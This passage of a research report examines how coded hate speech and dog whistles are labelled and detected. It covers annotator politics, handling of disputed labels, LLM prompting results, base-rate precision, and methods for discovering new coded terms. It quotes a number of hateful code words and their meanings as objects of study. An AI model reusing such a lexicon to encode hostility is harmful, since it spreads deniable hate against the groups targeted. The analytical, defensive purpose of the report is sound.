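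Many of the disputed terms had become the standard name for something. For one sentence containing "pro-choice", two annotators called the term a euphemism for supporting abortion or abortion rights, and two considered it just the usual name for a position. The researchers had classed every use of "pro-choice" and "pro-life" in their collection as euphemistic. That is at least even-handed, but a supporter of either cause could object that the name simply describes what they believe. The disagreement is about what "euphemism" means, so more careful reading won't settle it.

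Some euphemism datasets have more consistent labels. Two annotators for *Turkish Delights* (2024), a dataset of Turkish euphemisms, reached a kappa of 0.696 on 396 examples.

Dog whistles are similarly hard to define. Kruk and colleagues checked 400 passages that GPT-4 had labelled as coded. They judged 85.3 percent correct when they counted only the meaning in the Mendelsohn glossary, and 89.4 percent when they also counted other coded meanings, such as "terrorists" used to mean liberals. Most of the remaining errors were passages that referred to the coded meaning without endorsing it, or used it unintentionally. In 2001, for example, Cynthia McKinney, a Democratic member of Congress, warned that Muslims feared an American "terrorist campaign" would become a war on Islam. She was drawing attention to the association between Muslims and terrorism rather than exploiting it. Some scholars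 count unintentional dog whistles and others require intent, so annotators need to know which rule to follow before they start.

### How annotators' politics change the labels

The best-known evidence comes from *Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021). In its first study, 641 Americans rated 15 posts for offensiveness and racism, and answered questions about their politics and beliefs. Five of the posts were anti-Black without using slurs, and some were deniable, such as "I don't get government benefits just for being white".

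More conservative annotators rated the anti-Black posts as less racist. The correlation was −0.441, so politics accounted for about a fifth of the variation in ratings. Annotators' scores on a scale of racist beliefs correlated more strongly with their ratings, at −0.574. Part of that correlation is close to circular, because the scale measures denial of racial inequality and resentment of minorities. One of the posts claimed that anti-Black racism "isn't that big of a deal". Someone who agrees with that will score high on the scale and is unlikely to call the post racist.

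Conservatives were not less sensitive across the board. They found harmless swearing slightly more offensive than liberals did, with a correlation of 0.171.

The second study was closer to how researchers build real datasets, with 173 annotators, 571 posts and six ratings per post. Annotators with more racist beliefs again rated anti-Black posts as less racist, but the association was weaker, and the study found no significant association with political leaning for those posts. Unlike in the first study, some posts contained slurs, which may have left less room for disagreement. The first study's large correlations are best cited alongside these weaker results.

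Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues (2023), in *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers*, compared political parties directly. Around 20 people judged each of 2,310 YouTube comments on cable news videos, including at least six Republicans, six Democrats and six independents. The researchers had to set those quotas because 66 percent of the people in their pilot were Democrats. They then calculated kappa between the groups' verdicts:

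| Groups compared | General politics | Abortion | Guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans and Democrats | 0.34 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Democrats and independents | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Independents and Republicans | 0.39 | 0.36 | −0.03 |

The abortion results look political, with Republicans and independents on one side and Democrats on the other. The gun results are harder to explain that way, because a partisan split should leave at least two of the groups in reasonable agreement, and no two groups agreed more than chance would predict. Careless answers or a very uneven mix of labels could also produce these results. Checking how well two halves of the same party agreed on the gun comments would help distinguish these explanations.

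The study also asked annotators to guess what members of the other groups would find offensive, which the researchers call vicarious offence. On abortion, Republicans and independents largely agreed about what would offend Democrats (kappa 0.57), but their guesses matched Democrats' real answers no better than chance (−0.05 for Republicans and 0.00 for independents). Democrats did no better at guessing what would offend Republicans on abortion (−0.01). A team with no members of a particular group can therefore agree on how to label that group's views and still be wrong about them.

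*Hope vs. Hate* (Pofcher, Homan and colleagues, 2025), a later study with a similar design, found a smaller party gap. One Republican, one Democrat and one independent labelled each of 3,750 comments as positive, negative, neutral or irrelevant towards LGBTQ people. Agreement (kappa) was 0.408 between Democrats and Republicans, 0.396 between Republicans and independents, and 0.477 between Democrats and independents. Party made a difference, but even Democrats and independents, the closest pair, disagreed often, so most of the disagreement must have other causes.

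One of their examples suggests that annotators sometimes answer a different question from the one on the form. The comment congratulated America on a boycott, with the slogan "GO WOKE GO BROKE" and a pun on "trans" in the name of the brewer Anheuser-Busch. The Republican annotator marked it as positive towards LGBTQ people, and the other two marked it as negative. The Republican may have been recording approval of the comment rather than the comment's attitude towards LGBTQ people.

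Conservatives don't always apply fewer hate labels. In *Wisdom of the LLM Crowd* (2026), a study of posts about US elections, they used the hate speech label more than other annotators did, though the association with ideology was modest (Cramér's V of 0.17, on a scale from 0 to 1). A plausible reason is that each side more readily notices hostility towards its own people. If so, the effect of an annotator's politics depends on whom the text attacks, which a study that uses only anti-Black posts can't test.

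Many datasets don't give enough information to check the annotators' politics. *Web(er) of Hate* (2025), a survey of hate speech datasets, found that dataset creators persistently underreport who their crowd annotators were. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026) used six annotators to label TikTok comments about immigrants. It describes the six in detail but lists as a limitation that they weren't screened for political orientation.

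### Would it help to recruit the people concerned?

If outsiders miss codes, it seems natural to recruit labellers from the groups that the codes target. Many people in these groups have had reason to learn what hostile speakers mean, though they aren't the in-group in the sense used here.

Munir and colleagues recruited half of their annotators for relevant experience, such as having migrated or belonging to a minority religion. These annotators found the posts more relevant to their own lives than the others did, but did not rate the posts as significantly more harmful.

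A short interview had more effect. Before labelling, some annotators discussed a related situation with a chatbot, which turned their answers into a personal narrative they could refer to. Their average harm rating was 3.12 out of 5, compared with 2.78 among annotators who had no interview, and they agreed with each other less (alpha was 0.066, compared with 0.111). The researchers think the interview reminded different people of different experiences. They admit it may also have hinted at the answer they wanted, though they regard the wider spread of ratings as evidence against that. But ratings would also spread out if only some annotators followed the hint.

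People from the same community also disagree with each other, so one gay annotator, for example, can't represent all gay readers. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) finds that attitudes to reclaimed slurs vary widely within each group the slurs target.

### Throwing out the disputed examples

Many researchers deal with disagreement by removing the disputed examples. *Turkish Delights* dropped every example that split four annotators two against two. Pofcher and colleagues excluded the 11.3 percent of comments that received three different labels from the data for their main model, but kept them for their models of each party.

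Leaving disputed posts out of a test set can make a detector look more accurate than it is. Suppose annotators agree on 800 of 1,000 posts, and a detector gets 95 percent of those right but matches a later expert ruling on only 55 percent of the other 200. Its accuracy is 87 percent over all the posts, but it would be 95 percent on a test set without the disputed ones. Posts that use deniable language are especially likely to be left out.

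Kruk and colleagues kept only examples on which two members of their team agreed. They discarded fewer than five examples for this reason, leaving 224 across two test sets. Such close agreement suggests that the examples were clear to begin with, or that the two team members, who worked from the same glossary, had learned to interpret coded language the same way. Either way, the test scores don't show how well a model would do on passages that informed readers disagree about.

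### What to do with disagreement

The alternatives to deletion rest on different ideas about whether a right answer exists.

| Method | What the system learns from | Assumption about the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | The most common label for each text | There is one, and most annotators will find it |
| Expert labels | The judgement of people who have studied the codes | There is one, but most people may miss it |
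| Label distribution | The share of annotators who chose each label | Readers can reasonably differ, and the spread is worth predicting |
| Modelling each annotator | Each person's own labels | There may be a different one for each reader |
| Politically balanced panel | Labels from equal numbers on each side | None until someone decides how to combine the labels |

*The Origin and Value of Disagreement Among Data Labelers* (Sang and Stanton, 2021) describes majority voting as the normal practice. It suits tasks where annotators make random mistakes, which tend to cancel out, but out-group annotators make the same mistake. In the experiment on Bush's "wonder-working power", 89 percent of Pentecostals and 9 percent of the general sample recognised the hymn. At those rates, a majority of five Pentecostals would recognise it about 99 percent of the time, and a majority of five people from the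 general sample less than 1 percent of the time. Adding more annotators from the general sample would lower that second rate further.

Experts are the better choice for deciding whether a code exists because they can overrule an uninformed majority. But there are few of them, and they may share political assumptions or rely on the same glossary. Like people who compile lexicons, they should have to give evidence that some group of hearers uses the coded meaning.

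Sap and colleagues suggest predicting how labels vary instead of averaging them into one verdict. A system trained this way might estimate that 20 percent of readers would find a post racist. With coded language, those readers may be the only ones who know the code, or they may be seeing a code that isn't there. Asking annotators to explain their reading, as Gavidia and colleagues did, helps distinguish the two cases.

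Modelling annotators separately keeps more information than merging their labels. Pofcher and colleagues trained separate models on labels from Democrats, Republicans and independents, then ran all three on new comments. The Democratic and independent models agreed with each other (0.670) more than either did with the Republican one (0.572 and 0.573), so the models reproduced the divide among the annotators. Party is still a crude guide to how an individual will label. According to research that Munir and colleagues review, an annotator's earlier labels predict their later ones much better than demographic details do. Whoever runs such a system must also choose whose predicted judgement to act on.

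A politically balanced panel stops one party's members from outvoting another's merely because more of them signed up. But balance doesn't ensure that its members know the code. A Republican, a Democrat and an independent who have never heard of "Day of the Rope" will all miss its abbreviation, "DOTR".

The best method therefore depends on the question. Whether some community hears a second meaning in a phrase is a fact about that community, and a few well-informed people can be right about it when everyone else is wrong. There is no comparable fact about whether the phrase is offensive, so reporting the spread of labels from a balanced panel is more honest than reporting a single verdict. Annotators can answer both questions about the same text if researchers ask them separately. Researchers should publish every individual answer, because readers can work out the majority from those answers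 but not the reverse.

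## Deciding whether a known term is being used as a code

Most entries in a lexicon of codes are also ordinary words. "Soy" usually means a bean, but people on some internet forums use it to mock liberal men as weak and effeminate. Disambiguation is the task of deciding which sense a known term has in a given text. Software has long done this for words like "bank", where the rest of the sentence normally makes the sense clear because the writer wants everyone to understand. Someone using a dog whistle wants only some readers to recognize the coded sense, and may choose the rest of the sentence so that the innocent sense fits too.

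### From a keyword match to a verdict

To build Silent Signals, a dataset published in 2024, Kruk and colleagues first searched for terms from the Mendelsohn glossary in congressional speeches since 1900 and comments from 45 controversial subreddits, which are Reddit's topic forums. The search found about 6 million matches from Reddit and 1.1 million from Congress. It recorded only the first keyword in each text, so a text with two possible codes was a candidate for only one of them.

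The next choice was how much of the surrounding text to keep. Kruk and colleagues kept whole Reddit comments but cut congressional speeches to three sentences. Short excerpts take less computation to process, but they can leave out important evidence. The excerpt from Josh Hawley's speech, for example, left out the passage on Nussbaum. The Reddit comments also came without the conversations they belonged to.

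The researchers then wrote a prompt for GPT-4 that contained Wikipedia's definition of a dog whistle, the term, its covert meaning from the glossary, and ten texts that used the term. GPT-4 had to label each text as coded or not and explain why. The researchers included ten texts together to help GPT-4 compare coded uses with ordinary ones.

The prompt supplied the covert meaning, so the task didn't require GPT-4 to have seen the code before. But a prompt like this covers only one covert meaning, and a term can have several.

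### Asking the same question several times

A language model can answer the same question differently each time. To deal with this, Kruk and colleagues ran each prompt one, three or five times and kept only the verdicts that never changed. Lowering the model's temperature, a setting that controls randomness, also makes answers vary less, but it reduced precision by up to 10 points.

The researchers tested the method on 124 hand-labelled texts containing 13 different dog whistles. With repeated runs, GPT-4's precision on coded uses reached 96.2 percent, though its recall fell. Gemini did much worse as the number of runs rose, because its answers varied more. Google's service also blocked some answers about texts with words such as "terrorists" and "groomers", even after the researchers had turned off its filters for harassment and harm. Mixtral, a French open model, sometimes returned refusals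 for texts containing "fatherless". Refusals like these will make a detector miss some of the offensive texts it is most needed for.

The researchers then ran GPT-4 three times on about 100,000 of the keyword matches. It consistently labelled 16,550 of them, about one in six, as coded. The true share could be higher because the method discards some coded uses, but flagging every keyword match would probably still be wrong most of the time.

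In the hand check described earlier, precision on these examples was 85.3 percent, well below the 96.2 percent on the small test set. A smaller share of coded texts could explain the drop. If half of the test texts were coded, 96 percent precision means GPT-4 was 24 times as likely to flag a coded text as an ordinary one. At the same ratio, precision falls to 86 percent when only one text in five is coded. The full dataset also covers 298 dog whistles instead of 13, and some of the added terms were probably harder to classify.

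Asking a model the same question several times removes only the errors that vary from run to run. It does not help if the model always mistakes a quotation for the writer's own opinion.

Agreement between different models has a similar weakness. *Can Large Language Models Replace Human Coders?* (2026) is a benchmark for social-science text labelling. It includes only posts that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.1 all labelled the same way, and the author then checked those labels. The best low-cost models matched 97 to 99 percent of the labels and could process 50,000 posts for a few dollars, which makes repeated runs affordable. But leaving out posts the three models disagreed on has the same drawback as discarding examples that annotators dispute.

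### Finding the code without being told the term

Kruk and colleagues also set a harder test, in which the models received a definition of a dog whistle and a sentence, but no term or covert meaning. The models had to decide whether the sentence contained a dog whistle and, if so, identify and define it. The test used the same 100 sentences that the crowdworkers had judged. The table gives the percentage of correct answers. "Examples" means that the prompt included a few solved cases.

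| Task | Crowdworkers | GPT-4, no examples | GPT-4, examples | Gemini, examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there a dog whistle? | 66.8 | 85.0 | 86.6 | 86.7 |
| Which words are it? | 49.0 | 59.8 | 71.1 | 75.5 |
| What does it mean? | 47.3 | 54.6 | 67.0 | 73.5 |

Scores fell at each stage. Models often correctly reported that a sentence contained a dog whistle but then picked out a different provocative phrase. Someone who saw only the first answer would have thought the model understood the sentence. The crowdworkers had an easier version of the last two tasks because they chose answers from lists, while the models had to produce their own.

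Of the 100 sentences in the top row's test, 50 used a glossary term as a code, 25 used one innocently, and 25 contained no glossary term. A program that flagged every glossary term would have been right on 75 of them, which makes the top row less impressive. GPT-4 beat that baseline by about 12 points without having the glossary. But only 25 sentences tested whether it could avoid flagging an innocent use, which is the central problem in disambiguation. With 100 sentences, the margin of error is about 7 points either way, so the test can't show which of the two leading models was better.

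### How much the prompt matters

An earlier experiment shows how much a score can depend on the wording of the question. Mendelsohn and colleagues asked GPT-3 for the covert meanings of 480 terms from their glossary, including some variant forms, using twelve prompts for each. Some prompts defined a dog whistle, and half contained the word "secretly", as in asking what a term secretly means. One of the researchers read all 5,760 answers and judged whether each gave the covert meaning.

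| | Without "secretly" | With "secretly" |
|---|---|---|
| No definition | 8.5% | 29.6% |
| With a definition | 43.7% | 54.3% |

Adding a definition and one adverb raised the success rate more than sixfold, so the 8.5 percent understates what GPT-3 had learned about the codes. GPT-3 did better on formal terms (56.0 percent of answers) than on online ones (29.4 percent).

The test included only terms from the glossary, so it couldn't measure how often the hint causes false alarms. The word "secretly" implies that there is a hidden meaning to find, which could easily lead a model to report one in an innocent text.

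*IYKYK* provides some evidence of this trade-off. It tested models on vocabulary from Stormfront, a white supremacist forum, and Incels, a misogynist one. In one task, models had to decide whether a word belonged to a forum's in-group language. Adding sample posts that used the word raised recall for most models but lowered precision. The researchers suspect this happened because the prompt revealed where the posts came from, which connected even ordinary words with an extremist group.

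Sample posts helped much more when a model had to define a term. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, correctly defined 44.7 percent of the Incels terms when the prompt contained only the term and a definition of in-group language. With fuller instructions and ten sample posts, it got 90.3 percent right. With ten posts, it got 73.5 percent of the Stormfront terms right, perhaps because Stormfront users rely more on acronyms and symbols, which are hard to work out from context.

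The samples have to show the coded sense, though. "Apache" can refer to a transphobic meme, but all ten posts the researchers supplied for it were about helicopters. Someone has to check which sense each example uses before the examples can help a model tell the senses apart.

### Does a written policy help?

A platform that wants consistent decisions can put its written policy in the prompt. Patel, Mehta and Blackburn (2025), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Detecting Antisemitism*, tested this by giving eight open models the International Holocaust Remembrance Alliance (IHRA) definition of antisemitism. Many governments have adopted the definition, but critics object that some of the examples published with it treat criticism of Israel as antisemitic. People applying the same definition had labelled 17 percent of the 11,315 test tweets as antisemitic. The test covered overt as well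 as coded antisemitism.

Expanding the policy text from the IHRA's short definition to include its examples helped most models but made Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 24B less accurate.

A prompt that told the models how to read a tweet worked better. Its five steps included looking for sarcasm, coded language and quotations, checking whether the writer was promoting antisemitism or raising awareness of it, and considering the writer's attitude to Jews. With this prompt, Llama 3.1 70B reached an F1 of 0.66, the best result on the full set and 0.09 higher than with the policy alone. Surprisingly, most models seemed to do better without the step of comparing the tweet with the IHRA definition.

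Asking the model repeatedly and taking the majority answer barely improved its score. On an earlier version of the dataset, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.72 with a single answer and 0.73 with the majority verdict from 30. This suggests that most of its errors were consistent across runs, and repetition can't fix those.

The models might also have scored higher than an F1 of 0.66 if they had had the same evidence as the annotators, who could look at images, links and replies while the models were given only the text. Patel and colleagues read the tweets that models had missed and found some that they couldn't have labelled as antisemitic from the text alone either.

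### Results from 2026

Firoozfar and colleagues tested three more recent models on their 2,000 TikTok and Bluesky posts. All the prompts contained the same four solved examples, and some also included a taxonomy, or list of the ways people encode meanings. The researchers compared their own taxonomy of eleven mechanisms with four older ones and with no taxonomy. The table shows how well the models decided whether a post contained an indirect expression.

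| Model | Recall, no taxonomy | Recall, new taxonomy | False positive rate, no taxonomy | False positive rate, new taxonomy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 60.3% | 77.2% | 6.7% | 10.0% |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 71.9% | 80.2% | 9.4% | 14.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 | 66.9% | 73.4% | 9.7% | 9.7% |

The new taxonomy helped all three models find more coded posts, but GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 4.6 also flagged more ordinary ones. GPT-5.4's accuracy rose the most, from 78.5 to 84.3 percent. It was slightly less accurate with two of the older taxonomies than with none. A plausible reason is that a model treats a list of mechanisms as complete and gives less weight to anything missing from it.

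These scores cover every kind of indirect expression, and many of the posts contained algospeak. Dog whistles usually belong to a harder category, which consists of existing expressions that have taken on a new conventional meaning, such as "accountant" for a sex worker. With the new taxonomy, GPT-5.4 detected 71.1 percent of posts containing one of these expressions, compared with 94.0 percent of posts with altered spellings. Stronger models have come out since, so these figures don't show the limit of what models can do.

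A similar difference appears in *"Newspaper Eat" Means "Not Tasty"*, the study of coded Chinese reviews on Google Maps. Some reviewers write "fried chicken" to mean "super", because the two sound alike in Mandarin, but in a restaurant review the phrase may also be literal. In identifying the type of code, DeepSeek-V3.2 had an F1 of 0.47 for sound-alikes that are real phrases and 0.59 for those that make no sense as written.

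The trade-off between recall and precision was large on the simpler task of detecting coded reviews. Gemini-2.5-Flash found 92 percent of the coded reviews with 67 percent precision, while Qwen2.5-7B found 43 percent with 80 percent precision. DeepSeek-V3.2 found 79 percent with 77 percent precision, for an F1 of 0.78.

Firoozfar and colleagues later ran their own prompts on 800 of these reviews, about half of them coded, and got very different results. DeepSeek V4 found only 11.5 percent of the coded reviews without a taxonomy and only 25.5 percent with the new taxonomy. With the same change, GPT-5.4 went from 17.1 to 41.6 percent and Sonnet 4.6 from 53.6 to 78.6 percent.

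The prompts are a more likely explanation for the newer DeepSeek model's worse result than a large decline in its ability to read Chinese. The original study defined coded language broadly and gave examples of its own categories. The later study used prompts written for social media, which limited coded language to expressions whose hidden meaning was sensitive or likely to attract moderation. A hidden complaint that the food was "not tasty" is unlikely to meet that definition. If this explanation is right, the model "missed" many of the reviews because it followed different instructions from the annotators.

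### What happens when codes are rare

The invented example at the start of the report had a base rate of 1 percent, and most of the detector's flags were wrong. The same calculation is possible for GPT-5.4, using its measured error rates and this formula:

precision = (recall × base rate) ÷ (recall × base rate + false positive rate × (1 − base rate))

With the new taxonomy, GPT-5.4 had a recall of 0.772 and a false positive rate of 0.100. If one post in 100 were coded, its precision would be:

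(0.772 × 0.01) ÷ (0.772 × 0.01 + 0.100 × 0.99) = 0.00772 ÷ 0.10672 ≈ 0.072

Among 10,000 posts, GPT-5.4 would flag 77 of the 100 coded ones, along with 990 ordinary ones, so about 7 percent of its flags would be correct. The next table shows the same calculation at other base rates.

| Share of posts that are coded | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|
| 44.8% (the test set) | 86% |
| 10% | 46% |
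| 1% | 7% |
| 0.35% | 3% |

The last row uses a base rate from the Chinese study, in which researchers read 5,391 restaurant reviews before building their benchmark and found that 19, or 0.35 percent, were coded. Other subjects and platforms will have different rates, but this one shows how rare coded language can be in an ordinary collection of text.

The prompt that did best on the test set might not be the best choice on a platform. If 1 percent of posts were coded, GPT-5.4's precision would be 8 percent without the taxonomy, slightly higher than with it. In every 10,000 posts, adding the taxonomy would catch 17 more coded posts but raise about 330 more false alarms.

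These calculations may be too pessimistic because they assume that GPT-5.4 would make errors at the same rates on a platform as on the test set. Firoozfar and colleagues deliberately included many posts with suspicious terms, so the ordinary posts in their test were probably harder to recognize as ordinary than random ones. In the test, the false positive rate was 12.7 percent on TikTok but only 2.1 percent on Bluesky. At a base rate of 1 percent, about 6 percent of flags would be correct on TikTok and 28 percent on Bluesky. For half of its flags to be correct at that base rate, GPT-5.4 would need a false positive rate below 0.8 percent with the same recall.

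Searching for known terms first improves precision considerably, because the model then judges only texts that contain a listed term, and far more of these are coded than in a random sample of posts. If one in six were coded, as the Silent Signals results roughly suggest, the same error rates would give a precision of 61 percent. Precision could be lower in practice, because innocent uses of a suspicious word are harder to recognize as innocent than random posts are. The search would also miss every code that is not in the lexicon.

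### False alarms from swearing, names and topics

Many false alarms come from surface cues, which are words or subjects that often accompany hostility but don't establish it. In *Profanity as a cue*, Ye, Song and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of swearing by changing only the swearing in sentences from HateCheck, the test suite that Mendelsohn and colleagues had used with Perspective API. They ran the test on Perspective, several small open language models, and Llama Guard 3, which Meta trained specifically for moderation.

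One change replaced a swear word with a blank marker. In harmless sentences such as "The fucking train is late again", this made the models much more accurate, often nearly perfect, so their earlier errors must have come largely from the swearing. In hateful sentences, the same change made the models less accurate, so they had also been relying on swearing to recognise hate. The second result is less clear because, as the researchers acknowledge, removing the offensive word made some of the sentences less hateful.

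They also tried adding a swear word to sentences that had none. This caused many false alarms on harmless sentences, more so in the larger models than the smaller ones, but had little effect on how the language models classified hateful sentences. Llama Guard 3 handled both changes better than the general-purpose models, which suggests that training for the task can reduce the problem.

Some of the harmless sentences may not have stayed harmless after swearing was added. The swear word came at the end, in some cases as a separate exclamation. After a neutral remark about refugees, a lone "Fuck." can sound like a comment on the refugees, so a person might have flagged some of those sentences too.

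Swearing is an especially poor cue for detecting dog whistles, which usually appear in polite sentences. Relying on it will tend to flag people who are merely annoyed.

Patel and colleagues found other misleading cues when they examined 260 tweets that all eight models had got wrong in the same way. Offensive language, tone or stereotypes accounted for 28 percent of these errors, including most of the false alarms. One false alarm was a sarcastic tweet whose writer pretended to be shocked by the idea that George Soros doesn't control all Jews. Quotations or news reports accounted for 25 percent of the errors, including most of the missed cases.

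Some errors were much simpler. In one tweet, the writer had typed a "k" instead of the "l" in "likes", which accidentally produced a slur for Jews. In another, the writer regretted missing a giveaway of bobbleheads of the baseball player Kiké Hernández, whose name resembles the same slur. All eight models labelled both tweets as antisemitic. A keyword filter would make these mistakes too, and avoiding them is one of the main reasons to use a language model instead.

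The evidence about group names is less direct. Plain group names raised toxicity scores in the Perspective test described earlier, but all the test sentences were hateful, so the test can't show how often a name gets a harmless sentence flagged.

Sensitive topics probably cause false alarms as well. All eight models in the antisemitism study flagged a tweet claiming that weapons made in Israel were being used for genocide. The human annotators hadn't labelled it as antisemitic, because it criticised Israel's actions without using an antisemitic trope. But the tweet combined a sensitive topic with a serious accusation, and either could have triggered the flag. Changing only the country in the tweet would help show which one did, since a model that relied on the accusation alone would flag the tweet for any country.

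## Finding codes that are on no list

Discovery means finding coded expressions that are not yet in the lexicon. A discovery system searches a large collection of posts and proposes candidate terms, and a person then decides which of them are codes. A poor system mostly wastes that person's time, so a useful measure is how many false candidates they must read for each true one.

### Words that appear in similar places

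Most early systems assumed that words with similar meanings appear near the same other words. If people on a forum write "skypes" where others would write "Jews", the two words will have similar neighbours. Word2Vec, a program from 2013, turns this idea into arithmetic. It gives each word a vector, which is a list of perhaps 100 numbers, and adjusts the numbers until words with similar neighbours have similar vectors. The usual measure of closeness is cosine similarity:

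similarity(a, b) = (a · b) ÷ (|a| × |b|)

The cosine similarity of two word vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. A researcher starts from a seed, usually a known code, and lists the words closest to it.

Word2Vec gives each word only one vector, even if the word has several meanings. Zhu, Gong and colleagues (2021) point out in *Self-Supervised Euphemism Detection and Identification for Content Moderation* that the vector for "ice" therefore mostly reflects sentences about frozen water rather than those in which it means methamphetamine. Word2Vec has the same problem with most dog whistles, because their ordinary meaning is more common than the coded one.

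In *Determining Code Words in Euphemistic Hate Speech Using Word Embedding Networks*, Magu and Luo (2018) looked for codes by finding words that seemed out of place. They studied Operation Google, a 2016 campaign that replaced the names of groups with brand names and other innocent words. They collected 850 hateful tweets containing "skypes", kept the nouns, and removed words that were openly negative, very general or very specific. They used word vectors from news articles, where "google" has little connection to hateful words, so a code's vector should be far from those of the words around it in a tweet. They linked words that appeared in the same tweet, used the distance between their vectors as the strength of each link, and ranked words by how well connected they were to other well-connected words.

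The method ranked "Google" (a code for Black people), "skittle" (Muslims) and "yahoo" (Mexicans) first, second and third. "Car salesman" (liberals) came fourth, but 232nd in a ranking by frequency. "Butterfly" (gay people) only reached 215th, and the method could not find three other codes because they had no vectors in the news model. It also needed some pruning by hand.

### Filling in the blank

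A masked language model learns to guess a missing word from the rest of a sentence. Zhu and colleagues used one called BERT, on the assumption that a code can go wherever the plain word could. Their method starts from plain words such as "heroin" and needs no known codes. It blanks out the plain word in each sentence and checks what BERT would put there. Some sentences are no help, since "Why is it so hard to find ___?" could be about jobs. The method therefore keeps a sentence only if one of the plain words is among BERT's top five guesses. It then adds up each candidate's probabilities over the remaining sentences:

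score(candidate) = Σ P(candidate fills the blank in sentence m)

The researchers tested this on 1.27 million Reddit posts from forums about drugs and dark web markets. Five of the top 10 candidates and 36 of the top 100 were on the US Drug Enforcement Administration's list of drug slang, compared with one and nine for Word2Vec.

In a preliminary test on racial slurs, the method produced many false matches. Zhu and colleagues think this is because people in those posts used slurs loosely and interchangeably with general swearing, whereas a drug term like "pot" always means marijuana. Many political codes also have vague meanings, so they may produce false matches too.

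BERT could propose only single words. *Euphemistic Phrase Detection by Masked Language Model* (Zhu and Bhat, 2021) extended the method to phrases such as "black tar" (heroin). The software collects common phrases, uses Word2Vec to keep the 1,000 closest to the drug names, and ranks those by how well they fit the blanks. Three of the top 10 phrases and 11 of the top 50 were on the official list.

Filling in blanks suits codes that replace the name of a thing or group. It is less suited to "law and order", which doesn't stand in for a particular word, or to a row of coloured hearts, which can follow almost any sentence.

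### Words that a community overuses

Another approach needs no seeds. It looks for words that members of a community use more than other people do. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) measures this:

PMI(user, word) = log [P(word, given the user) ÷ P(word in general)]

The score is positive when someone uses a word more often than the general rate. *Inducing lexicons of in-group language with socio-temporal context* (de Kock, 2024) describes LISTN, a system that uses these scores and was built with more than 4 million posts from the "manosphere", a loose collection of online communities hostile to women. LISTN gives every user and every word a vector for each month, sorts the users into five clusters, and scores each word by its highest relevance to any cluster in any month.

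The test set had 1,803 words, of which 52 percent were in-group terms. LISTN's average precision, which summarises precision over all cut-offs in a ranking, was 0.77. Random order scored 0.52, Word2Vec with known terms as seeds scored 0.56, and the best method using PMI alone scored 0.68. Adding information about which users posted in the same threads didn't help.

These scores are better evidence about detecting slang than about detecting dog whistles. Except for terms from existing lexicons, de Kock tested only words missing from a vocabulary based on news and Wikipedia, such as "foid", an insulting word for a woman. Invented insults are easy to recognise, and people who use them can't easily deny what they mean. LISTN also gives each word one score per month, even if the word is used in several senses.

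*IYKYK* used LISTN to find candidates on the Incels and Stormfront forums, this time including ordinary words. LISTN proposed 3,050 words for each forum, and specialists confirmed 1,401 for Incels and 399 for Stormfront. That is 1.2 false candidates for each true one on Incels and 6.6 on Stormfront. Incels users often build new words from the same parts, and 570 of the forum's confirmed terms contained one of seven common fragments, such as "maxx" or "cel".

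Of the language models that classified the same words, Llama 3.3 did best, with an F1 of 80.0 percent for Incels and 64.4 percent for Stormfront. Without the words containing common fragments, the best Incels score fell to 71.0 percent.

The specialists mainly judged whether seeing a word in a neutral setting would make them more likely to think the writer belonged to the community. Under their instructions, open insults and the names of people important to the group also counted, so a moderator looking only for words with hidden meanings would have to sort the confirmed words again.

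### Comparing contexts with known antisemitic terms

American University's tool looks for antisemitic terms that are not yet on any list. According to The Conversation, it first picks terms that are frequent in a post but rare on the platform as a whole. It then turns the words around each term into a vector and calculates how close that vector is to the contexts of known antisemitic terms.

Kikkisetti and colleagues report an F-score of 72 percent for an early version and recommend that people check its output before a platform uses it. The team collected the posts by searching for known antisemitic terms, so the score would probably be much lower on a random sample. Similar contexts can also mislead, because people who condemn a conspiracy theory use much of the same vocabulary as those who promote it.

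### One seed through EarShot

EarShot, a system from Sasse, Aguirre and colleagues (2024), in *Making FETCH! Happen*, compares whole posts instead of single words. It assumes that a post containing one code will resemble posts containing others. With "deep state" as the seed, it could work like this:

1. A small language model turns every post in the collection into a vector, so that posts with similar meanings are close together.
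2. EarShot finds the posts that contain "deep state". One might complain that the deep state is turning Americans against each other.
3. For each of these posts, EarShot retrieves the nearest other post. In this case, it could be a real post from Gab, a social network popular with the far right, which accuses the "#DeepState-#Oligarchy" of trying "to divide and conquer us".
4. A larger language model receives the retrieved post with a definition of a dog whistle, and lists any it finds.
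5. "Oligarchy" goes on the list of candidates for a person to check.

This is the DIRECT version. In the cheaper PREDICT version, a hate speech classifier or a language model first discards posts that seem innocent, and a keyword program then picks out the most important words from the rest.

Sasse and colleagues present "oligarchy" as a new dog whistle, citing that post, but they don't say which seed led them to the term. They argue that, like "deep state", it can hint at secret Jewish control. But the quoted post doesn't mention Jews, and many people on the left use "oligarchy" openly to complain about the power of the rich. A reviewer would need more evidence before adding it to a lexicon.

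### How well the methods find hidden terms

FETCH! is a benchmark that hides known codes and tests whether a system can find them. It gives the system 20 percent of the listed codes that occur in a collection of posts as seeds, and the system has to find the other 80 percent. There are three collections:

- **Reddit:** 16,000 posts from Silent Signals, all of which GPT-4 had labelled as containing a dog whistle.
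- **Gab:** about 300,000 posts.
- **Twitter:** 7 million tweets from 2017 to 2022, of which 1 million contain a term from the Mendelsohn glossary.

The benchmark combines precision and recall into F0.5, which gives precision more weight than F1 does:

F0.5 = 1.25 × precision × recall ÷ (0.25 × precision + recall)

The table shows the best version of each method by F0.5. The last column is calculated from precision.

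| Posts | Method | Precision | Recall | F0.5 | False candidates per true one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | Word2Vec | 5.50% | 8.40% | 5.91 | 17 |
| Reddit | Masked model | 1.85% | 3.36% | 2.03 | 53 |
| Reddit | EarShot PREDICT | 14.86% | 13.45% | 14.55 | 6 |
| Reddit | EarShot DIRECT | 20.31% | 56.30% | 23.29 | 4 |
| Gab | Word2Vec | 1.64% | 4.12% | 1.86 | 60 |
| Gab | Masked model | 0.23% | 9.47% | 0.28 | 434 |
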